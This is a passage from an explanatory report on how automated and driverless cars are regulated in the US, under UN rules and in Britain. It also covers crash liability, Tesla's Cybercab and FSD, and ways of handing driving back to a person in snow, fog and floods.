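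NHTSA learns how these systems drive mostly from crash reports. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a serious crash within five days if automation at Level 2 or above was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash is serious if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. At Level 3 and above, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle needed towing, and companies must report most lesser crashes monthly. The penalty for failing to report is up to $27,874 per violation per day.

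A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operating domain. The last is very important for hard conditions, because outsiders could use it to learn whether a car that crashed in fog should have been driving itself.

If the reports suggest a defect, NHTSA opens an investigation, as it did into FSD in poor visibility. The company usually ends the investigation by declaring a recall, which may be just a software update. Members of the public can also start the process by petitioning the agency. In September 2026 a petitioner sent NHTSA three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) shows that the agency began evaluating the petition on 9 October.

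Cars that do not meet the standards, for example because they have no brake pedal, need an exemption before they can go into service. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the first exemption for a commercial passenger service, covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Applicants must describe the operating domain, the remote monitoring, and what the car does in an emergency or when it cannot continue. This review is the closest thing to federal approval of how a car drives, but it applies only to cars whose physical design does not meet the standards. Carscoops (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Zoox must also publish a map of where its cars operate and keep its remote operators in the United States, and that the government can withdraw the exemption over a serious safety problem.

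NHTSA is also rewriting the standards so that fewer companies need exemptions. It has proposed changes to six, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said recently that final rules were close, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). The agency has begun work on a standard for the driving itself through a three-year, $5 million programme, and has pilot-tested junction scenarios with several companies. It has not said when it will propose the standard or whether the tests will include snow or floods.

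### Arizona and California

States decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads. Arizona requires a company to give the police a plan for dealing with its cars, and to declare in writing that the cars comply with federal standards, can obey traffic law and can reach a safe stop. Arizona does not test those claims, but it can fine the company for traffic violations and suspend the registration of an unsafe car.

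In California, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must cover 50,000 miles in each phase and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicles and the operation are safe. A company offering driverless taxi rides also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

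The mileage requirement is a weak test. At Urmson's rate, human drivers would make about one crash-causing mistake in 100,000 miles, so even a fairly dangerous car could get through 50,000 miles without a crash. The miles could also all be driven in sunshine. Officials therefore have to rely mostly on the safety case, and its value depends on how well they can judge it.

After approval, companies must report crashes, mileage and every case in which a driverless car gets stuck in a live lane and needs a person to drive it. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), officials previously knew about stuck cars only from news reports and social media. Companies must now report how long each stoppage lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. They must also answer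 emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order.

Enforcement against individual mistakes is weaker. Police can now give a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty. The officer leaves it in the car, and the company must then forward it to the DMV. A separate law, SB 1246, allows local fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

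None of these permits covers Level 2. In California, a company needs a permit to test even one car with an eyes-off feature, but it doesn't need one to sell any number of cars whose drivers are supposed to watch the road.

### The UN rules and Britain

Most of Europe, Japan and many other countries apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations. These require a national authority to approve a type of vehicle or system before it goes on sale. The United States does not take part.

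UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged. It prohibits carmakers from misleading customers about what the system can do, and requires them to report safety problems to the authority after sale.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, covers eyes-off driving on motorways. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. It must also record takeover requests and handovers. The carmaker has to show how the car detects fog and other conditions that shorten the range of its sensors, and how it responds, such as by slowing down, refusing to engage or handing back control. An approving authority checks this before sale, whereas NHTSA asked Tesla similar questions about FSD only after nine crashes.

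Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a separate system for cars that drive themselves. A company must obtain authorisation and is then responsible for how the car drives. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Some cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who need not watch the road but must be fit to drive and respond to a takeover request. Cars without one will need a licensed operator to oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving without authorisation. The government planned pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027, so most of the Act's protections have not yet been tested in a real case.

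| Where and what | Before sale or service | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States, driver assistance | The carmaker certifies the car, and nobody approves the feature | Reports of serious crashes, investigations, recalls |
| Arizona, driverless | A police plan and a written statement | The same, with more crash reports, and the state can suspend registrations |
| California, driverless | State permits, after staged testing and a safety case | The same as Arizona, with reports of stuck cars, and the state can restrict or suspend the service |
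| United States, cars outside the federal standards | A federal exemption | Conditions and reports, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption |
| UN rules, Levels 2 and 3 | A national authority approves the system | The carmaker monitors it and reports problems |
| Britain, under the 2024 Act | Authorisation, and an operator licence if nobody is in charge on board | Checks, investigations, fines, suspension |

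### One crash in fog

Suppose a car under automation hits a van that has broken down on a foggy motorway, and the van's driver goes to hospital and suffers losses of $400,000. American courts apply state law, which varies, so this is a general guide.

At Level 2, the car's driver is the obvious person to blame, because they had a duty to watch the road and slow down as the fog thickened. Their insurer would normally pay. The van's driver could also sue the carmaker, but would have to show that the system was defective or that the company had misled drivers about it. Such a claim succeeded in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked vehicle and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury assigned the other two-thirds to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and ordered Tesla to pay about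 $243 million, most of it punitive damages. The same split in the fog crash would make the driver liable for about $268,000 and the carmaker for $132,000.

At Level 3, liability depends on whether the car asked the driver to take over and how long before the crash it did so. If the car never noticed the fog, or crashed four seconds after asking, the driver was entitled to be watching a film, and the carmaker would probably be liable. If the driver had ignored the request for 20 seconds, they would probably share the blame, but the carmaker might too, because by then the car should have been stopping by itself. Both sides would need the car's record of when it gave the warning. This uncertainty is part of the reason carmakers are cautious about selling Level 3.

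At Level 4, the passenger had no duty to do anything, so the van's driver would claim against the taxi company and would not have to prove that the passenger was inattentive. California requires companies to show that they can pay a judgment of $5 million. The taxi company might try to recover some of the money from a supplier, or argue that the van should have had its hazard lights on.

Under a separate 2018 law in Britain, the insurer of a car that was lawfully driving itself pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Under the 2024 Act, a user-in-charge would be immune from prosecution for how the car drove. They would lose that immunity if they failed to take over within the time the request allowed.

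A human fallback can protect a company legally even when it does not prevent the crash. After Herzberg's death, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term fits a driver warned one second before impact much better than one who spent the journey texting.

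The reporting requirements would also differ. If the crash had only damaged the vehicles, with one needing a tow and no airbags deployed, the maker of the Level 3 or Level 4 car would have to report it within five days, while the maker of the Level 2 car would not have to report it.

### Correcting one fleet or millions of cars

Before April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and hit a fire engine in August 2023, the agency instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It suspended the permit two months later, after learning that Cruise had not told it that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. The new rules let the DMV limit a fleet's size and the hours, roads or weather in which it drives, so the agency could now ban a company from driving in snow but let it continue on dry days.

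The DMV used this power to ban Waymo from freeways in November. According to Potter, before lifting the ban it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. When Waymo itself paused freeway rides everywhere, its whole fleet's behaviour changed at once, and regulators could easily check the change.

Software in private cars can change almost as quickly, but owners' habits change more slowly. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to make Autopilot check more carefully that drivers were paying attention. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Some owners will also delay updates. British insurers can limit cover if an owner fails to install an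 update that the owner knows, or ought to know, is critical to safety.

Carmakers could avoid much of this by making safety updates compulsory or by switching the feature off in fog for all drivers. This would be less disruptive than suspending a taxi fleet in one way, because owners could still drive their cars. But owners who have paid for the feature would object, and a regulator would find it harder to tell whether a change had worked, because NHTSA does not collect the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate.

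### How Tesla has responded

Tesla runs driverless taxis in Texas but keeps drivers in its Bay Area cars, which lets it carry passengers without California's driverless permits. A driverless application requires 50,000 miles of testing under a state permit. The distance itself is not much of an obstacle, since Tesla's owners were covering it with FSD about every two and a half minutes in the spring, but their journeys don't count as permitted testing. Because Tesla keeps drivers in the cars, California's regulators see none of the evidence that a driverless application would require.

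Germany's transport ministry considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that Tesla had renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe by 9 October, and that Germany was backing Tesla's application for approval across the European Union. Tesla also agreed that the car may exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allowed up to 50%.

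A driver-assistance system's name matters for safety because the driver of a Level 2 car must understand that they are still driving. Tesla's new German page kept most of the old claims, including that the system is seven times safer than human drivers. In the United States, Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, instead of applying for an exemption as Zoox had. In audit query AQ26002, NHTSA is examining the technical data behind that decision and how far Tesla relied on a judgment that certain standards do not apply to such a car. Tesla had until 30 October to answer, after a 30-day extension, and IT之家 had found no news of the outcome by early December.

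Zoox also certified its own vehicle at first, and NHTSA investigated. The agency closed that case in August 2025 when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that the company remove or cover any statement that the vehicle met the standards, according to The American Bazaar. If NHTSA reached a similar view of the Cybercab, Tesla might need an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 cars a year. If the agency finishes rewriting the standards first, the dispute may matter little for future cars. Tesla has kept adding Cybercabs. The query is about the vehicle's equipment, so even a complete answer would not show the public how well a Cybercab drives through a flood.

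### Lighter rules or stricter ones?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delaying driverless cars also leads to injuries. Waymo was driving about 200 million miles a year in the first half of 2026, and by its own comparison it has 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have about 620 more injury crashes a year over the same distance. Different rules in each state also make expansion slower and costlier, and NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a "patchwork". *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an op-ed from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the state's permitting as slow and bureaucratic.

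This is a strong argument for letting Waymo continue where it has a good record, but a much weaker one for a new company, or for Waymo in its first Denver snowstorm, where the benefit is still a guess. If regulators act only after crashes, people will be injured before regulators learn how the cars handle snow.

*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes testing these exceptional situations. Companies would identify the conditions in which ordinary driving rules may fail, demonstrate what the car does when its confidence drops, and define what remote staff can authorise. Morrison moved some way in this direction in July, when he warned companies about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and a bill in Congress would turn that warning into binding standards with civil penalties (Holland & Knight, 2026). *Push for local control of driverless vehicles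 continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local officials, including in San Diego, also want more power.

Smith and Wansley welcome robotaxis with reservations and argue that regulators should act now. A few companies can follow complicated rules more easily than millions of owners can, and regulating them is politically easier while their services are new. Cities found it hard to impose rules on Uber and Lyft once voters were using them every day. By the same reasoning, the best time to regulate driver assistance may have passed, since FSD alone has 1.74 million subscribers.

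Their argument also explains an imbalance in the present rules. Authorities demand the most from the companies that are easiest to supervise, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. A driverless taxi company must file a federal report if one of its cars does $1,100 of damage to a parked car, but a Level 2 crash that wrecks two cars may not require one. Stricter reporting for driver assistance would cost carmakers little, because their cars already transmit much of the data. It would also help settle whether the human fallback works.

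Smith and Wansley also propose that robotaxi companies keep enough cars to serve the public in an emergency. That would matter to people who had given up their own cars and needed to leave before a flood. But safety may require the company to take its cars off the road before the storm arrives, as Waymo did in San Francisco in November. A regulator that wanted both safety and evacuation would have to require another way out, such as buses or cars with human drivers.

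## Can one car drive itself in easy conditions and leave hard ones to a person?

Most of the trouble with a human fallback comes from asking a person to take over a moving car. A car could avoid this by stopping first. It would drive itself within its operating domain, so its owner could read or sleep. Before leaving that domain, it would park somewhere safe and the owner would take over.

In this case, the car stops before handing over to a person. Koopman argued that robotaxis should bring a person in only once the car is stable, and the argument applies just as well to a private car.

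### What it removes and what it demands

If the car stops before handing over control, the driver has no deadline for taking over. The one driver in 100 who needs more than ten seconds to respond causes no danger if the car is parked, and someone who needs 45 seconds to understand a confused scene can take five minutes. The owner can also look at the weather and decide not to go on.

The car, however, has to be a Level 4 vehicle, able to reach a parking place without the owner's help, because the owner may be asleep. So the carmaker has to solve the same problem as a driverless taxi company, at least in good conditions, and then add a steering wheel and pedals. The owner has to be licensed, sober and awake enough to drive when the car stops.

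The car also needs warning of bad conditions well before it meets them. If a motorway has an exit every 15 kilometres, a car that has just passed one at 110 km/h needs about eight minutes of good road ahead. On a rural road with 40 kilometres between decent stopping places, a car travelling at 90 km/h needs nearly half an hour. Its sensors can't detect conditions that far ahead, so it depends on forecasts, road reports and other cars.

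Forecasts are least reliable around freezing. Richard Hershberger, a commenter on 4brad, described a time when the forecast was 33°F and rain, but the temperature dropped two degrees. Road crews had not treated or ploughed the roads in time, and a half-hour drive took him two hours.

A carmaker can allow for such errors by leaving a margin. Suppose forecasts for the next few hours have a typical error (a standard deviation) of two degrees Fahrenheit. A car that accepted a trip at a forecast of 33°F would meet freezing temperatures about three times in ten. If it refused trips with a forecast below 36°F, the risk would be at most about 2%, but it would also refuse trips on many evenings that stayed above freezing.

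Planned roadworks are easier, since a road authority can publish them in advance. Sudden floods are harder, and a car may have to stop wherever it is. Even then, a licensed occupant with a steering wheel could move the car out of the way, which nobody on board the Waymo on Oak Street could do.

### One winter journey, four arrangements

Suppose a woman leaves work at six on a January evening for a town 150 kilometres away. The first 120 kilometres are on a clear motorway and take about 65 minutes. The last 30 are on a hill road covered in packed snow and take about 36 minutes. There is a service area where the hill road begins, and the forecast correctly shows where the snow is.

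With **supervised driver assistance**, she has to watch the road for all 101 minutes. The car steers on the motorway, and she takes the wheel at a moment she chooses before the exit. If she isn't paying attention, the feature may carry on to the slippery road and switch off there, leaving her to take over before the tyres lose their grip.

With eyes-off driving, the driver can watch a film for an hour, but she has to stay awake in her seat. The exit is on the car's map, so the car can issue the takeover request a minute or two early, on a dry road, and she then drives the hill road herself. This is about the easiest handover possible while the car is moving. If she does not respond, the car has to stop by itself, possibly in a live lane with traffic approaching at full speed.

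In a private driverless car with controls, she sleeps on the motorway. The car parks at the service area and wakes her, and she drives on when she is ready. If she does not wake, she is late but safe. If she drank wine before leaving, she is stuck there until someone collects her. She also drives the hill road herself.

A robotaxi company acts before the trip starts. It can decline the ride, so the passenger has to find another way home while she is still at the office. It can also take her to the edge of its service area, if a human-driven car will meet her there. If the company gets this wrong, she is stranded with nothing to drive.

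If the snow comes early and a car meets it ten kilometres before the service area, a car that slows to 40 km/h needs 15 minutes to get there. In the earlier snow squall, that was about the highest speed at which the car could stop within its lidar's range.

| Arrangement | Who acts | How long they have | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driver assistance | The driver, who slows down as the snow thickens | Several seconds to minutes, if she is watching | The car enters the snow too fast and may crash |
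| Eyes-off driving | The car slows down and issues a takeover request, then the driver takes over | Perhaps ten seconds | The car stops, probably in its lane, in poor visibility |
| Private driverless car with controls | The car drives slowly to the service area or pulls on to the hard shoulder, then the owner takes over | 15 minutes for the car, no deadline for the owner | The car stops in a bad place, and the owner has to move it or wait for help |
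| Robotaxi | The car does the same, then remote staff and a recovery crew take over | 15 minutes for the car, but the passenger may wait for hours | The passenger is stranded, and the car may block the road |

Before it stops, the private driverless car has to drive for a quarter of an hour in conditions its maker meant it to avoid, just as the taxi does. A handover at a stop therefore works only if the car can drive in somewhat worse weather than it would start a trip in. Otherwise it has to stop on the hard shoulder, where the owner might have to change seats beside moving traffic and then pull out from a standstill on snow. That is unpleasant, but she can at least leave, while the taxi passenger has to wait for a crew to drive through the same snow.

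Only the Level 2 driver has been watching the snow build up, because she has had to watch the road throughout, including for an hour on a clear motorway.

### Private driverless cars

Tensor, a start-up in San Jose, is trying to sell a car much like the one in this journey. Its Robocar has a steering wheel, developed with the safety supplier Autoliv, that folds away when the car drives itself. Just Auto calls this a "dual-mode strategy". Jewel Li, Tensor's chief operating officer, told Car Design News that Tensor saw the car industry as a business of personally owned vehicles, while others concentrated on shared robotaxis.

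According to IoT M2M Council's *TENSOR launches L4 car for private ownership*, the car has 37 cameras, 5 lidars, 11 radars and 8 water-level detectors. The detectors presumably register water once it has reached the car, which is useful but late in a flood. The article lists night, glare, fog and rain among the conditions the car can handle, but not snow, so an owner in Minnesota might often need to drive with the folding steering wheel.

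Tensor has not yet shown that any of this works in customers' hands. *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was promising deliveries that year. KTVU's *San Jose startup unveils first consumer-focused fully autonomous car* adds that expensive manufacturing and the maker's liability while the software drives could push up the price. A handover at a stop would at least make it clear who was driving, because the car would be parked between the software's turn and the person's.

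One of Tesla's two approaches is its October 2026 plan to let owners' ordinary cars, which have steering wheels, drive unsupervised inside its Robotaxi zones from the second quarter of 2027. *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own* (Mathews, 2025) gave a 2026 target for the same step, so the new date may slip too.

A fixed zone is the simplest kind of limit on where a car drives itself, because its boundary doesn't move and doesn't have to be forecast. An owner could ride to the boundary, park and then drive the rest of the way. In Miami the ride could be short, because the zone covered mostly West Miami and a strip towards Doral and Sweetwater when Lambert described it. It is unclear whether Tesla means to let owners use their cars this way, since it would manage the fleet itself. The zones are currently in Texas and Florida, so the plan will have to deal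 with floods long before snow.

Tesla's other approach removes the human fallback. In mid-November the company invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, plus a compulsory $299 a month. According to Potter in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, the terms do allow the car to drive its owner around, contrary to what Dow expected in October, but only within supported parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. Deliveries are due to begin in Austin in December.

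The owner of an ordinary Tesla can still drive it after they stop paying for FSD. TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) reports that a Cybercab can't be used on public roads without its subscription. It puts the Cybercab's five-year cost at about $47,600 before taxes, charging and insurance, more than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y.

*Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) reports from the sales agreements that Tesla can also change the approved areas at any time. If Tesla withdrew the cars during a storm, private owners would still owe the monthly fee. An owner in Tampa could not count on the car to leave the city ahead of a hurricane. The subscription includes roadside assistance, but it would be of little use if many owners needed it on the same evening.

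TechSpot's *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* (2026) described a video in which the car's central screen splits into a control panel and a camera view, with a hidden joystick that may let a person drive. That could help a recovery crew move a stranded car, but it is hard to imagine anyone using a touchscreen joystick on an icy hill.

### Do the two paths meet?

Sterling Anderson suggested in the interview quoted by The Next Web that once GM's private cars can drive everywhere a taxi fleet can, the company could offer them "in a robotaxi-type application as well." Other companies are already using one vehicle for both markets. Rivian, which makes electric cars for private buyers, agreed in March 2026 to a $1.25 billion deal with Uber that could put up to 50,000 driverless R2 cars into 25 cities by 2031. The first two, planned for 2028, are San Francisco and Miami, where snow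 is very rare.

Lucid, another maker of electric cars for private buyers, supplies two ride-hailing companies. Its cars for Uber, which use software from the start-up Nuro, began driverless tests in San Francisco in November, according to *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026). The European company Bolt plans at least 25,000 Lucids running Nvidia's software and will start by collecting data in Madrid in 2027, according to *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026).

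Anderson is probably right that the vehicles and software will become similar, but the fallback may still differ. A GM car that belongs to a licensed driver can park at the edge of a snowstorm and leave the rest of the drive to its owner. If the same car is a taxi, the passenger may be 15 years old, so the company needs remote staff and recovery crews, just as Waymo does. GM also has to move beyond its 2028 system first, which will still hand control to the driver while the car is moving.

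Tesla expects most of the cars it sells to end up driverless, like robotaxis. Lars Moravy, its vice-president of engineering, said in October that the company would in time "mainly deliver" fully autonomous vehicles to customers, beginning with the Cybercab. If other carmakers follow, a privately owned car will not necessarily have someone in it who can drive it.

### Sending a human driver instead

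A ride-hailing company can change the car instead of changing who drives it. It can send a driverless taxi on a clear day and a person in an ordinary car when snow is forecast. The company chooses before the trip, so nobody has to take control in a hurry.

Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) argues for a "hybrid network" of driverless cars and human drivers. Human drivers would cover the roughly 8,000 American cities Uber serves where it does not expect driverless cars to be workable in the foreseeable future. They would also step in when bad weather or blackouts force driverless cars to shut down. Uber says this avoids "permanent overcapacity", meaning a fleet large enough for the busiest evening of the year that stands idle the rest of the time.

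Uber has an interest in this conclusion because it earns money from both human drivers and its partners' robotaxis, and it competes with Waymo's own app in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its evidence also comes from its own records. It reports that trips are up and drivers' earnings have held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where human drivers and robotaxis share its app. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, where drivers compete with driverless-only networks, hourly earnings fell last year. But the two groups of cities differ in many other ways, including how many Waymos they have.

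The main objection is that enough drivers must be available when a storm comes. Uber estimates that one driverless car in California does the work of about four drivers, most of whom work part-time. A city that relied on 1,000 driverless taxis would therefore need about 4,000 drivers to replace them, though fewer if each worked a full day.

The cost depends on what those drivers do for the rest of the year. Suppose each accepted $1,000 a year to stay available. At four drivers per driverless car, that would be $4,000 a car, or about 62 cents a ride at Waymo's rate of 125 rides per car per week. If the company had to employ them all year at $40,000 each, the cost would be nearly $25 a ride, and the driverless cars would be pointless. These wages are invented, but they show that a standby workforce is affordable only if its members earn most of their living elsewhere.

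Uber says 61% of its drivers and couriers worldwide already use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week. But it also expects driverless cars to mean less work for many drivers in the long run, and someone who has stopped driving for Uber, and perhaps sold the car, will not come back for a few snowy days a year. Higher fares would bring some drivers out, but some passengers could not afford them.

If a company decides that the snow is too dangerous for its robotaxis and sends people out in their own cars instead, those drivers take on the risk. Experienced local drivers may well be safer in snow than the software, but nobody has measured this, and a driver who needs the money will find it hard to refuse.

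Templeton considered several other backups in a post on 4brad. An agreement between rival robotaxi companies to cover for each other would help if one had a software fault, but not in snow, which would stop both. He also suggested letting customers with a licence and some practice drive the taxis themselves using plug-in controls, but doubted whether this was wise in bad conditions.

### Who is left without a fallback?

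A handover at a stop doesn't help people who can't drive. Steve, the blind man in Urmson's talk, could use a private driverless car on most days, but on a snowy one it would take him to a car park and leave him there. A human driver sent by an app would take him all the way. Uber adds that some passengers need a person even in good weather, for example to help with a folding wheelchair or with getting in and out of the car.

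People who can drive would get out of practice. If an owner covered 12,000 miles a year, 3% of them in hard conditions, and let the car do the rest, she would drive 360 miles a year herself, all in snow, roadworks or heavy rain. She would drive as much in hard conditions as she does now, but she would no longer drive the other 11,640 miles, which help drivers keep their general feel for a car's steering and brakes.

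The problem would be worse for someone who had never had that practice. A person who got such a car at 17 would have driven about 1,080 miles by the age of 20, roughly what an ordinary driver covers in five weeks, and nearly all of it on the worst days. If the car parked before handing over, the driver would have time to adjust the mirrors but would still lack the experience to know how a car behaves on ice. Carmakers or insurers could ask owners to drive a certain distance by hand each month, though people who paid for a car that drives itself may not want to.

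Handing over at a stop also means the owner must decide whether to drive on through conditions the car can't handle, perhaps while tired and 30 kilometres from home. Hershberger pointed out that an emergency doctor may have good reason to drive on in snow that would keep someone else at home. A car with controls leaves that choice to the doctor, but also to a person who has been drinking, unless the carmaker adds a way to check.
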